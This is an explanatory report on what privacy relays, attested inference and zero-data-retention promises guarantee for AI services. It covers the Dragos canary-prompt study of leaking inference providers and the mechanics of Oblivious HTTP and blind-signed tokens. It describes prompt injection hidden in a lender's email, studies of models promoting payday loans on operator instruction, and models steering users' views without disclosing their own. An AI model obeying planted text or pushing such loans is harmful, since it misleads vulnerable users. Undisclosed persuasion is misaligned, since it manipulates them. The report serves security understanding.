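# What Privacy Relays and Attested Inference Can and Cannot Guarantee About AI Behavior

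## Who handles a request to an AI model, and what can be promised about it

A privacy relay is a server between a user and an online service that forwards the user's encrypted requests and hides the user's network address from the service. Attested inference, which vendors also sell as confidential or private inference, means running an AI model in a hardware-isolated part of a computer. The user's device checks the software in that part before sending anything. Phone makers and AI companies use both techniques to support the promise that a person can discuss private matters with a large model in someone else's data center without the people there reading them. Neither technique makes a model give good advice or stops a person from using the model to hurt someone else.

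Suppose a user receives a loan offer by email and asks the assistant on her phone whether to accept it. The assistant has to give a model the text of the email as well as her question, and perhaps other messages about her finances. The version of Siri that Apple (2026) announced in June works in a similar way, drawing on the user's messages, emails and photos. It runs partly on the device and partly on the servers of Private Cloud Compute (PCC), Apple's attested inference system. If the phone's own model cannot answer the loan question, the email leaves the phone, and several companies handle it.

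### The parties

One company can fill more than one of the roles below. The table shows what someone in each role could see or change without any protection in place. It includes the lender, who takes no part in the service but wrote much of the text the model will read.

| Party | Could see | Could change |
|---|---|---|
| Device maker | The question, the email, the answer and everything else on the phone | What the phone sends, which servers it accepts, how it displays the answer |
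| Relay operator | The user's network address and the time and size of each request; the content too, if the phone has not encrypted it for a server further on | Whether and when a request arrives; its content, if unencrypted |
| Cloud host | Whatever sits unencrypted in the memory of its machines | The software on those machines |
| Company running the model | The whole request and the answer | The model, its settings and the instructions that accompany the question |
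| Company that trained the model | Nothing, unless it also runs the model or receives copies | The habits that the model brings to every question about loans |
| Lender | Nothing, unless a reply or a link carries something back | The wording of the email, including any passage aimed at the model |

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, a security post from June 2026, says that for the most demanding requests, Apple controls the server software, Google Cloud houses the machines, NVIDIA and Intel supply processors, and the models build on the technology behind Google's Gemini family. Apple's 2024 post introducing the system, *Private Cloud Compute*, also describes a relay that a third party operates. Google is therefore both the host and a source of the model's technology, and a promise about what it can read as host guarantees nothing about how the model behaves. For other services, *From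 Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer chain that includes resellers and aggregators, which pass requests on to whoever runs the chosen model. It notes that the customer cannot verify what such a company actually serves without some further mechanism.

Encrypting the email on its way to the data center does little to stop the cloud host from reading it. A model normally computes on readable text, so something there has to decrypt the email first. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, point out that the prompt, the answer and the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) are all readable in the machine's memory during the computation. The host's operating system can read them there, as can the hypervisor (the software that divides one machine among several customers) and someone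 with physical access.

The company running the model can also alter the service without the user noticing. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposal for proving which model produced an answer, lists several ways: using a smaller model at busy times, using less precise arithmetic, reducing the reasoning budget, truncating the context window, or reusing a stored answer to an earlier, similar question. If the context is truncated, the model might never receive the paragraph about late fees at the end of the loan email, but its answer would sound just as confident.

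The company that trained a model can shape its reply without ever handling the request. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) put 220 questions with no correct answer to six models, first forcing each model to pick a side and then asking for advice as a user who leaned one way or the other. On public policy, three models adopted and amplified the user's position, one pressed its own, and two declined to reach a verdict. All six could argue either side at full strength when asked, so the differences were not due to ability, and Pradhan and colleagues attribute them to training. In discussions of hypothetical cases, 85% of the replies that argued against the user's stated view never disclosed that the model had a view of its own. Whether to take a loan at a ruinous rate comes closer to having a right answer than most of these questions do, so the figures do not transfer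 directly, but training can still influence the advice a model gives about such a loan.

### Encryption, signatures and attestation

*Public-key encryption* uses a pair of keys. Anyone may hold the public key and encrypt with it, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt the result. If the phone encrypts the loan question with a server's public key, the operator of the relay that carries the question cannot read it. The difficulty is knowing whose public key it is, since an impostor can also make a key pair.

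A *digital signature* addresses that difficulty. The holder of a private key computes a signature over a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that this holder signed exactly this message. The check establishes only the message's origin, so a false message also passes if it is correctly signed.

A *hash* is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of a file. Changing one character of the file produces a very different fingerprint, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly construct two different files that share one. Comparing hashes therefore shows whether two copies match, but not whether the file is any good.

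A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. On the servers that Asad and Grunseid describe, the processor encrypts the area's memory with keys that the host's operating system and hypervisor never have access to, and it detects attempts to tamper with the memory. The graphics processors, which do most of a model's computing, have a matching mode that extends the isolation to them and to the links between them. The machine's operator can start and stop the work but should not be able to read or alter it.

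When a TEE starts, the hardware computes a hash, called the *measurement*, of the software loaded into it. The hardware then signs a statement containing the measurement, using a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. This signed statement is the *attestation*. Before sending the loan email, the phone receives the attestation and a public key that belongs to the TEE. It checks the signatures and compares the measurement with those of software it accepts. If every check passes, the phone encrypts the email to that key and sends it. Otherwise, it sends nothing.

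Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, compress the aim of such machinery into one line:

Output = Program(Input)

The user gains assurance that the answer really came from running a particular program on her request, with no tampering in between.

### What counts as a guarantee

The claim "your data is private" is neither true nor false until someone specifies whom the data is private from. Here, a guarantee consists of a property, an adversary against whom the property holds, and the assumptions it needs. This follows standard practice in computer security. Lecture notes for an MIT course define security as achieving a goal in the presence of an adversary, and they require a threat model, which is a set of assumptions about what the attacker could do. Katz and Lindell, in their cryptography textbook, tell designers to state any unproven assumption precisely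 and keep it as small as possible.

For the loan email, a guarantee might be that the cloud host's administrators cannot read the text while the model processes it, provided that the processor's isolation works, nobody tampers with the hardware in the data center, and the software inside the TEE does not itself leak the text. The condition about tampering is important because, as Allen and colleagues explain, server TEEs defend against software attacks, and their designers gave up some resistance to physical attacks to protect very large memories at low cost. The user therefore has to trust the cloud host to guard its machines, even though the guarantee treats that host as an adversary. The user must also trust the chip's manufacturer, since nothing in the protocol would stop a manufacturer working with a spy agency from issuing valid attestations for a fake TEE. Engineers use the term "trusted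 computing base" for the hardware and software that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold.

A guarantee depends on which adversary is assumed, so two guarantees can differ even when the property sounds the same. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the confusion in the research to differences in this assumption. Researchers studying encrypted computation assume a curious provider. Those studying jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its own rules, assume a malicious user and an honest provider, while those studying malicious text in emails and web pages assume an innocent user and a hostile stranger. A defense against a curious provider may therefore do nothing about malicious text from a stranger.

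### Contracts, split knowledge and hardware

The simplest way to back a promise is a contract. Under the terms in Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*, dated December 2025, if the user is not signed in to a ChatGPT account, OpenAI must use the request only to answer it, must not train on it, and must not store it unless the law requires. If the user is signed in, OpenAI's own policies apply, and it may log the request and train on it. Providers use the term "zero data retention" for a promise to keep nothing after processing a request. The phone cannot detect a breach of such a contract. Apple said in 2024 that researchers have no general way to verify that a cloud AI service keeps no logs, and that a new version of the software can start logging sensitive data by accident. If a breach is discovered, the contract gives someone grounds for complaint.

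Dividing the knowledge between two companies makes a privacy promise harder to break. With a relay that follows Oblivious HTTP, the internet standard for this purpose, the relay operator learns the network address behind the loan question but not its content, and the service learns the content but not the address. This separation holds only if the two companies don't pool their records, and often only a contract forbids them to. The relay also doesn't hide identifying details in the request from whoever can read it, such as the user's full name at the top of the lender's email.

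Hardware and cryptography can make a forbidden act technically difficult. Cryptography alone could do this in principle, because protocols exist that let a server compute on data it cannot read. These protocols are far too slow for an assistant. In results compiled by Zhou and colleagues, one took about five minutes per token (a word or part of a word) with a seven-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards. TEEs slow a model down much less. Asad and Grunseid, who work for a confidential computing company, measured a throughput loss of about 1 to 3% on NVIDIA's Blackwell processors with well-configured software. They assumed the hardware was secure and measured only its effect on performance.

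Customers cannot add this protection themselves. Zhou and colleagues evaluated 50 defenses, of which customers and application developers could deploy 20 without the provider's help. None of those 20 is a hardware or cryptographic mechanism. If the company running the model does not offer attestation, the phone has nothing to check.

One service may rely on several of these foundations at once. PCC encrypts the loan email to attested hardware and sends the request through a relay. Under the privacy terms Apple published in September 2026, Apple may still collect the approximate size of the request and response, the features involved and how long the request took. Apple states that these records are not identifiable and not linked to the user's account. That promise is separate from the one about the email's content and needs its own evidence.

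### Six separate questions

For the loan request, a judgment about the service breaks down into these questions:

1. Who sent the request, and can anyone who handles it connect it to this user?
2. Who can read the email and the answer?
3. What software handled them, and is it the version that outsiders were able to inspect?
4. Which model answered: the one the company named, or a cheaper or altered substitute?
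5. How does that model behave when someone asks it about a loan?
6. Is the user doing harm?

*AEX* (2026), a proposal for adding verifiable records to the traffic of AI services, sorts existing methods by the question each can answer. Attestation of a trusted execution environment (TEE) shows what measured code is running. Tests on an endpoint's output provide evidence of which model it appears to serve. A signature on a web message shows which parts of the message it covers. Attested serving software could still load any of several models unless the attestation also covers the weights.

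Suppose the relay hid the user's address, only the TEE could decrypt the email, the phone accepted only published software, and the named model produced the answer. The answer is that the offer looks reasonable and she should accept it before Friday.

The lender may have planted that advice. A line in the email, in white type on a white background, could tell AI assistants to recommend the offer, an attack security researchers call prompt injection. Zhou and colleagues explain that models lack a reliable barrier against it because the company's instructions, the user's question and a stranger's text all reach the model as tokens in one sequence. Encryption would have protected the planted line all the way to the model.

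The company running the model may also have a deal with lenders. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) gave chat models instructions from the operator to promote certain payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost, and then sent messages from a user in financial distress. Ten models with downloadable weights promoted such a loan in 958 of 1,000 trials, and two older OpenAI models, gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4o, did so in all 200. Replies were scored by keyword, so a warning against a lender would also have counted as a promotion, although a manual check of 30 replies put that error below 2%. The experiment did not include the strongest current models. It does show that this harm can occur without tampering, when a model follows its operator's instructions.

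Attestation could cover the operator's instructions too, but an instruction to favor certain lenders can be hashed and attested like any other. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes attesting to the model, the sampling settings and the filtering policies together, and still calls for independent auditors to judge whether the attested configuration matches the declared policy. Allen and colleagues make the same point about the model, writing that its identity alone does not establish its trustworthiness. In their equation, the lender's planted line is part of the Input, the operator's instruction is part of the Program, and the Output follows from both as certified.

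The person holding the phone could also be a scammer who wrote the loan offer himself and asks whether a worried reader would accept it and which sentence might give the fraud away. The relay, encryption and attestation have to protect him as they protect the borrower, because their purpose is to keep outsiders from telling such requests apart. A company that could read requests might notice repeated drafts of the same fraudulent letter. Once it has made itself unable to read them, it must look for signs of harm elsewhere or rely on the model to refuse.

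## Finding where a request goes and what the contract covers

To judge the promise about her loan email, a user needs to know which companies receive the email, whether each can decrypt it, and what each has promised to do with it. A privacy setting may bind only the company that offers it, while the email also goes to others she has never heard of. She also needs to know whether each promise depends on something she does, such as signing in.

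### Apple's three routes

On an iPhone running iOS 27, the 2026 version, the loan question can go to the phone's own model, to PCC, or to ChatGPT through an optional feature Apple calls an extension. The promises for each destination have a different basis.

| Route | Who receives the readable email | What backs the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Model on the phone | Nobody outside the phone | Apple's control of the phone's software |
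| PCC | Software inside an attested TEE | Hardware isolation, which the phone checks before it sends anything |
| ChatGPT, not signed in | OpenAI | Terms that forbid training, and forbid storage unless the law requires it |
| ChatGPT, signed in | OpenAI | OpenAI's own policies and the settings of the user's account |

Apple's terms for the ChatGPT extension date from December 2025, before iOS 27. Under those terms, the extension stays off until the user turns it on. If she then says "Ask ChatGPT whether this loan is fair", Siri sends the request straight to OpenAI. If she doesn't mention ChatGPT, Siri assesses whether ChatGPT might be useful and asks her before sending anything. If the Confirm ChatGPT Requests setting is off, Siri can send the request without asking, so anyone tracing requests on a particular phone should check that setting first.

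OpenAI receives the request and any attachments, such as documents or photos. It also receives the user's country, time zone and language, the type of device, and the feature she was using. Apple hides her network address from OpenAI but passes on an approximate location based on that address, so that OpenAI can prevent fraud and comply with the law. If she has no ChatGPT account, OpenAI gets nothing tied to her Apple Account.

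Once a user signs in to ChatGPT, OpenAI can log and train on her attachments and session history as its own policies allow. Apple still hides her network address, but this does little to protect her privacy because her account identifies her to OpenAI. ChatGPT subscribers need to sign in to use paid features from an Apple device. Two people asking the same question about the same email on the same kind of phone can therefore be subject to very different terms if only one is signed in, and that person may have logged in months ago and forgotten.

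Apple keeps some records on this route too, including the number of requests and the approximate size of each request and response. When a request goes through Siri, Apple also collects information about the request itself. Users who opt in to the Improve Siri and Dictation program allow Apple to log the audio and transcript, which Apple says it does not tie to their accounts.

These terms cover only ChatGPT and bind only OpenAI. In September 2026, support for choosing a different assistant in Siri was visible only in code. If Apple opens Siri to other companies, users will have to look for separate terms for each one.

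### Routes through an aggregator

Suppose the user instead pastes the email into a budgeting app whose developer buys access to models from OpenRouter, an aggregator. The app sends the text to OpenRouter, which passes it to an inference provider, a company that runs the chosen model. Some providers are resellers and pass the text on again. Each connection is encrypted, but each company decrypts the text it receives and re-encrypts it before sending it on, so the encryption only protects against people intercepting the text in transit. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), researchers at the security company Dragos found that every company on such a route can see the whole prompt and response.

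One way around this, which most requests don't use, is for the user's software to encrypt the prompt to an attested machine at the far end. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) explains that an aggregator in the middle then cannot read the message it carries.

Each company on the route can also leak the data it stores. *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in October that an aggregator had left a database containing users' chat records open on the internet. Even a careful provider at the end of the route could not have prevented this.

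### What zero data retention promises

The usual contractual protection against these risks is zero data retention (ZDR), although OpenRouter's documentation rules out only "routine storage". A customer can require ZDR for a whole account, a group of models or a single request. OpenRouter then sends the request only to *endpoints* that it lists as having a ZDR policy. An endpoint is a provider's entry point for a particular model, and one provider may have different policies for different endpoints.

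The setting therefore filters providers by their commitments, which OpenRouter compiles from their policies and from special agreements with some of them. When OpenRouter can't establish a provider's policy, it assumes that the provider both stores prompts and trains on them. This is a sensible default for unclear policies, but it doesn't help when a provider breaks a clear one.

Customers can also confuse ZDR with weaker settings. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* notes that switching off training in the account settings excludes providers that train on prompts but not those that only store them. A separate setting controls whether requests can go to providers that may store data, and it allows them by default.

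Even where everyone keeps to the terms, "zero" has exceptions:

- OpenRouter does not count a copy in a provider's working memory as retention. Some providers keep repeated parts of prompts there to avoid processing them twice.
- The setting does not apply to plugins and tools such as web search, which other companies may run under their own policies.
- A customer who has a private agreement with a provider can declare it to be ZDR. OpenRouter routes requests on the strength of that declaration and does not verify it.
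- In a planned update dated October 27, 2026, OpenRouter said it would screen all requests, including ZDR ones, for child sexual abuse material, and might keep what it flags for human review and reporting.
- Some endpoints may keep prompts for safety monitoring. Unless the customer chooses otherwise, a ZDR request from an ordinary account can go to one of these, while a request from an enterprise account cannot.

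A small developer can easily miss the last exception. The maker of the budgeting app might set the ZDR option on every request and truthfully tell users so, without knowing that the account's default still allows endpoints that store some prompts.

### When a court order overrides a promise

Exceptions for legal duties are harder to plan for, because they can arise from a lawsuit in which the user has no part. When The New York Times sued OpenAI, the court ordered OpenAI to preserve its users' content at the request of the newspaper and other plaintiffs. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the company normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, and removes the inputs and outputs of business customers' programs from its logs on a similar schedule. Under the order, it had to keep them indefinitely.

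The order covered users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and developers without a ZDR agreement. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or developers using ZDR endpoints. OpenAI appealed. Its obligation to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025, but in an October update the company said it still held a limited set of user data from April to September 2025. The newspaper was still demanding that data. OpenAI said only a small, audited legal and security team could access it, and that it would not hand it over at that time.

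A user who deleted a chat in May 2025, relying on the 30-day promise, could have found five months later that OpenAI still had it. The promise failed because the data existed for a period during which a court could order OpenAI to keep it. ZDR was more reliable because, according to OpenAI, the company never stored those prompts and answers, so the order had nothing to apply to.

That protection depended partly on what the court chose to order. A contract between two companies cannot stop a court from requiring one of them to start keeping records, and many contracts state this. Apple's terms for using ChatGPT without an account allow OpenAI to store whatever the law requires. OpenAI's description of who was affected did not mention people who reached ChatGPT through Apple, so a borrower would have had to ask whether the order applied to her.

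### Two million planted secrets

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports an attempt to check from outside whether providers keep to their ZDR agreements. Between July and November 2026, HD Moore, chief research officer at Dragos, and his team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web link and a set of fake credentials that appeared nowhere else, which security researchers call *canary tokens*.

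KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* describes the credentials, many of which were working keys to empty Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud accounts that recorded every attempt to use them. Nobody could guess such a key, and no legitimate system had reason to try one, so any use meant that someone had read the prompt containing it. Dragos could then look up the model, router and privacy setting used for that prompt.

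This identifies the prompt that leaked but not the company that leaked it, since the prompt may have passed through several. To identify the company, the researchers needed patterns across many prompts. In the largest breach they found, they had planted a couple of hundred AWS keys. They sent each key only once, to a single provider, in one of several brief windows in late October. The thief took every request from those windows. Some of the keys were in requests that the provider rejected before any model ran, so the thief was probably copying traffic as it reached the provider. KBY Technologies adds that this is Dragos's interpretation, not a confirmed cause. If it is right, the copying happened before any retention setting could take effect.

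The team also mapped the routes. Each request included the address of an image on a Dragos server, and any system that fetched the image revealed its own network address and the time. The researchers also sent slightly malformed requests. A router that receives an error from the next company tends to wrap it in its own error message, so the layers of the final message show the chain of companies. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred included a system it could not identify.

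#### Three breaches

Dragos found attackers stealing data from three hosting providers, which it did not name. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), the earliest breach began in mid-July, and none of the three companies knew until the researchers told them. Some of the requests stolen in the two smaller breaches carried the ZDR flag, but Moore wrote that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside.

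The thieves in the largest breach wanted access to cloud accounts. They tested some of the keys within hours, searched the accounts for stored files and more passwords, and tried to create new users so they could get back in later. Secrets from two of the providers turned up together on one rented server, which suggests that one attacker had compromised both. The providers had processed the planted prompts alongside real customers' requests. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, reports Dragos's view that the attackers almost certainly copied the customers' requests too.

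ZDR might still have limited the damage from a one-time theft of stored logs, since a thief gets less if the provider has stored less. The flag doesn't protect against someone who copies requests as they come in.

#### Resellers who read the traffic

Other leaks happened without a break-in. One inference marketplace, which Dragos also left unnamed, sends requests to whichever seller offers the lowest price. The researchers found sellers who undercut the others and logged the requests they received. Many seemed to be private individuals on home internet connections. One of them, working from a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them.

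A customer could end up at the marketplace without choosing to. The Hacker News reports that one of the stolen keys had gone out through a different router, which was forwarding part of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. The router's operator has since told Dragos that it has stopped. With the budgeting app, neither the borrower nor the developer would have known that a stranger in France was on the route, and neither would have had a contract with him.

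#### A lab that opened the links

Between July and October, a Chinese AI lab's systems fetched the secret links from more than half of the planted prompts sent to its models, and from about two-thirds of those marked as ZDR or "no data collection". The lab's systems also fetched links from prompts sent to American hosting companies that resell its models, so choosing an American host had not kept those prompts from reaching the lab.

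Twenty-four days after the researchers sent one of the prompts, someone posted its secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, and concluded that whoever posted it was reading from a stored copy of the full prompt.

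Dragos did not name the lab in its report, but The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), citing Reuters, says Dragos later identified it as MiniMax.

### How OpenRouter and MiniMax responded

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), posted on November 22, announced that the company had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints. Some of those endpoints belonged to providers the researchers had flagged, and OpenRouter included others as a precaution. It notified customers who might have been affected and said the research had shown no breach of its own systems. It is adapting the canary method to test providers continuously and checking network paths for undisclosed forwarding. An endpoint that lost its ZDR status will need "appropriate assurances and validation" to regain it.

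The announcement links to notices from Novita, Phala and Together, and says that not every affected provider has published one. By December 1 OpenRouter had not said which three providers it removed, and they may not be the three that Dragos found breached. Miller reports that the removed providers were apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. Phala sells only attested inference and had a breach of its own. Miller notes that providers of attested inference are therefore overrepresented among the three, since all such providers together carry 0.5% or less of the tokens that OpenRouter processes. A customer who wants to know whether a particular request was exposed has to rely on OpenRouter's notification or on whatever the provider has published.

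*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* summarizes the explanation MiniMax gave on November 24. A security monitoring system had extracted links from some of the requests that other companies forwarded to MiniMax, including requests marked ZDR. It stored the links in security logs and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax said it had switched the mechanism off on the forwarding paths it had confirmed and deleted the links from its logs. Apart from the opening of the links, it found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or responses had reached third parties.

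Even if this account is true, the company could still have broken its promise, because it stored a link that was part of the prompt. The link may also be the most sensitive part. The loan email could easily contain a "view your offer" link that opens the borrower's application without a password. A system that follows that link sees her income and address, even if it stores none of the email's text.

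The Feishu episode shows that someone had kept the link for more than three weeks, but it doesn't establish what else, if anything, MiniMax kept. Dragos took the episode as evidence of a stored prompt, but an employee could also have used the link's first eight characters to find the complete link in a security log of extracted links. As a precaution, Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, advised customers who had used three of them to treat any password or key in their prompts as exposed.

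### What planted secrets can and cannot detect

A used credential is strong evidence, because there is no innocent reason to log in with a stranger's key. A fetched link is weaker evidence, because security scanners open links, and so do models with a search tool while answering a question. Timing can help rule out the second explanation. One large American provider was still visiting a secret link more than two months after a single request to its search service, much too late to have been part of the answer. Even then, the visit proves only that the provider kept the link, and is little evidence of who read the rest of the text.

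The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence than an alarm. Suppose that someone with access to a provider's traffic copies each prompt with probability *c*, and tries any secret found in a copied prompt with probability *u*. If the events are independent, the chance that *n* planted prompts all stay quiet is

(1 − *cu*)^*n*

If *cu* is 1%, a tester who sends 100 prompts has a 37% chance of noticing nothing, and one who sends 500 has less than a 1% chance. Real thefts are more clustered. The attacker in the largest breach took everything during a few short windows, and the couple of hundred keys involved amount to about one in ten thousand of the prompts that Dragos sent. A customer testing a provider with a few prompts a week would probably have missed those windows.

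Sending more prompts does not help if *u* is zero. A provider that stores every prompt but never acts on the secrets planted in them sets off no alarm. Neither does a provider that trains on the text, or an employee who reads the loan email out of curiosity and ignores the link. A thief who suspects a trap can avoid using the AWS keys and sell everything else.

Dragos recommends that customers plant their own canaries, choose the providers behind an aggregator themselves, avoid reseller marketplaces, and check that a privacy setting really changes where requests go. A developer can do all of this for the budgeting app, and it would catch a careless thief or an undisclosed reseller, but not a provider that secretly kept the borrower's email on disk.

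## Checking a relay that hides the user's network address

A planted secret can expose a provider that misuses the loan email, but it doesn't hide who sent the email. A relay does that by hiding the user's network address, which often points to a single household. A service that sees the address can combine months of requests into a profile, even if the user never gives her name. When the address is hidden, the service has to decide whether to accept requests from a phone it can't identify.

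### How Oblivious HTTP carries a request

PCC's relay uses Oblivious HTTP. Thomson and Wood, in *Oblivious HTTP*, define the protocol, which places one encrypted message inside another. Ordinary web encryption (HTTPS) protects the connection from the phone to the relay and the connection from the relay to the gateway. Inside both connections travels a request that only the gateway can open. For the loan question, the exchange runs as follows:

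1. The phone fetches the gateway's *key configuration*, which contains a public key, a short number identifying that key, and the algorithms to use with it. The phone must be able to confirm that the configuration really comes from the gateway.
2. The phone creates a fresh secret for this one request. Using the gateway's public key, it produces a sealed form of the secret, called *enc*, and it encrypts the question under a key derived from the secret.
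3. The phone sends the key's number, *enc* and the encrypted question to the relay.
4. The relay copies them into a new request of its own and sends that to the gateway, which sees the relay's network address where the user's would have been.
5. The gateway uses its private key to recover the secret from *enc*, decrypts the question, and hands it to the server that will answer.
6. The gateway picks a random number, the *nonce*, and uses it to derive a key for the answer. It encrypts the answer and returns it with the nonce through the relay.
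7. The phone still has the secret, so it derives the same key and decrypts the answer.

The key for the answer comes from this calculation:

answer key = Expand(Extract(*enc* ‖ *nonce*, *secret*), "key")

Here ‖ joins two strings of bytes, *secret* is a value that both ends derive from the exchange in step 2, and Extract and Expand are standard functions for turning a secret into a key. The relay receives *enc* and the nonce but not the secret, so it cannot read the answer or forge one, although it can block a message.

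The relay can also send the same request twice. A repeated question about a loan only wastes computing time, but a repeated instruction to accept the loan could do harm. Thomson and Wood leave it to the service to reject duplicates, for instance by remembering every *enc* it has seen in the last few minutes. Their protocol also prevents a chat answer from appearing word by word, because the phone cannot decrypt any of the answer until all of it has arrived.

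### What each company sees

| Information | Relay alone | Gateway alone | Both, if they pool records |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's network address | Yes | No, only the relay's | Yes |
| The question, the email and the answer | No | Yes | Yes |
| The time and approximate size of each message | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which of the gateway's keys the phone used | The key's number | Yes | Yes |
| Whether two requests came from the same phone | Usually, from the address | Only if the content or an unusual key gives it away | Yes |

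The two companies could easily pool their records. The relay copies the encrypted request unchanged, so they could match their logs exactly by looking for the same *enc*.

The gateway can see the user's question, which matters a great deal for AI services. *Oblivious Is Not Always Private* (Servan-Schreiber, 2025) argues that Oblivious HTTP suits requests that reveal little, such as crash reports, but fails when the request contains the user's own documents. Servan-Schreiber writes for Tinfoil, a company that sells attested inference, and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the lender's email supports his argument because it has the borrower's name at the top.

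With PCC, the phone also encrypts the prompt to particular PCC nodes, the servers that run the model. Apple states that its gateways and load balancers do not hold the keys to decrypt it. If PCC's relay and gateway pooled their records, those records could show that this user sent a request at 9:14 and roughly how long it was, but not the text of the loan email.

The relay also makes it harder to target one person. An attacker who has broken into a single PCC node and wants this borrower's email has to get her requests sent to that node. The load balancer gives each phone a small set of nodes to choose from, without information identifying the phone's owner. Apple points out that the attacker would have to compromise both the relay and the load balancer to steer requests by network address.

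### The limits of the standard

The separation depends on the relay and the gateway having different operators, which Thomson and Wood make a condition of the protocol. No step in the exchange tests this, so a phone would detect nothing unusual if one company secretly ran both. The relay must also not add anything to the request that identifies the user, which some web software does by default when it forwards traffic. It may add less specific information, such as a rough location, if the user's software has information about what kind of details to expect.

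The protocol's guarantees do not cover traffic analysis. An observer who watches both sides of the relay may be able to match messages by their timing and size. Padding the messages, delaying them, or mixing them with a lot of other people's traffic makes this harder.

A dishonest gateway could more subtly track users by handing out different keys. If a million phones use one public key and the gateway gives this borrower's phone another, it can link all her requests for as long as her key lasts, even without her network address. If one of those requests contains her name, the gateway can attach the name to all the others. Less drastically, it could divide the million phones among a thousand keys, hiding each user among only about a thousand others.

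The relay can read the key's number, so it might notice a rare key. But the gateway can give several keys the same number and try each private key until one works. Thomson and Wood require applications to guard against this danger but let each application choose how. One approach is for phones to get the key from a public source that shows everyone the same value, so that a special key for one user would be visible to others.

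Anyone who steals the gateway's private key can decrypt every request encrypted to that key, if they have copies of the requests. To get copies, they need the relay's help or a way to get past the HTTPS encryption. A gateway can limit the damage by regularly replacing its key and deleting the old one.

### Permission without a name

Running a large model costs money, so the company behind it wants to serve only its own customers and limit how many requests each one can send. Companies usually do this by having customers log in, but a login reveals the user's identity, which the relay is meant to hide. Limiting requests by network address doesn't work either, because all users' requests arrive from the relay.

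With blind-signed tokens, the service first checks that the user is entitled to a request, then signs a token for her without seeing what it signs. She later sends the token with her request through the relay. The service can verify its own signature but cannot tell whom it signed the token for.

The RSA version works with remainders. The issuer publishes a large number *n*, the product of two secret primes, and an exponent *e*. It keeps a private exponent *d*, chosen so that raising a number to the power *e* and then to the power *d* gives back the original number modulo *n*. The phone makes up a random token and turns it into a number *m* by hashing and padding. It then picks a random number *r* that shares no factor with *n* and hides *m* behind it:

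1. The phone computes *m*′ = *m* · *r*^*e* mod *n* and sends *m*′ to the issuer.
2. The issuer signs it by computing *s*′ = (*m*′)^*d* mod *n*, which equals *m*^*d* · *r* mod *n*.
3. The phone removes the disguise by computing *s* = *s*′ · *r*^−1 mod *n*, which leaves *m*^*d* mod *n*, an ordinary signature on *m*.
4. When the phone spends the token, anyone can check that *s*^*e* mod *n* = *m*.

An example with small numbers shows why the issuer cannot recognize the token. Let *n* = 55, *e* = 3 and *d* = 27, and suppose the phone needs a signature on 8. It picks *r* = 3 and sends 8 · 3^3 mod 55, which is 51. The issuer, which sees only 51, returns 51^27 mod 55, which is 6. The phone divides by 3 and gets 2, which is a valid signature because 2^3 = 8.

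The issuer has a record of signing 51 and later receives the pair 8 and 2. But 51 could just as well have hidden 17, with *r* = 42. For every token that someone later spends, there is exactly one *r* that would connect it to the 51, and the issuer has no reason to favor any of them. With properly formed keys and a truly random *r*, unlimited computing power would not help. (A real *n* has hundreds of digits, because anyone who can factor *n* can compute *d* and sign tokens for himself.)

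Dishonest use of keys can defeat this scheme too. An issuer that signed one user's tokens with a key it used for no one else could recognize those tokens when she redeemed them, so everyone needs to be able to see which signing keys are in use.

### PCC's two kinds of token

According to IronCore Labs, a data security vendor, PCC follows RFC 9474, the internet standard for RSA blind signatures, which Apple also uses in iCloud Private Relay, its relay for web browsing. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, describe how PCC combines two tokens:

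1. The phone proves to Apple's Identity Service that it may use PCC. This server knows who is asking. It blind-signs a long-lived *Token Granting Token* (TGT) for that user and device.
2. The phone sends the TGT through the relay to the Token Granting Service, which checks it and blind-signs a batch of *One-Time Tokens* (OTTs).
3. With each request, the phone attaches an OTT that the PCC gateway can read. It puts the TGT inside the part that it encrypts for the PCC node.
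4. The gateway checks the OTT. The node decrypts the request, checks the TGT, and answers.

If there were only one kind of token, the Identity Service would have to issue more whenever the phone ran out, so it would learn how heavily each named customer used the service. Because there are two kinds, the Token Granting Service can count usage without knowing the customer's name. It can also refuse a TGT that someone has abused.

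Token counting matters more now that Apple sells larger allowances. La Rocco's *KI-Kontingente im Detail* (November 2026) reports that each token permits one connection to PCC and that a user's daily quota depends on the feature, the device and the iCloud+ subscription. If the servers could tell which plan a token came from, each subscriber would be hidden only among the others on the same plan.

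### What researchers found in Apple's tokens

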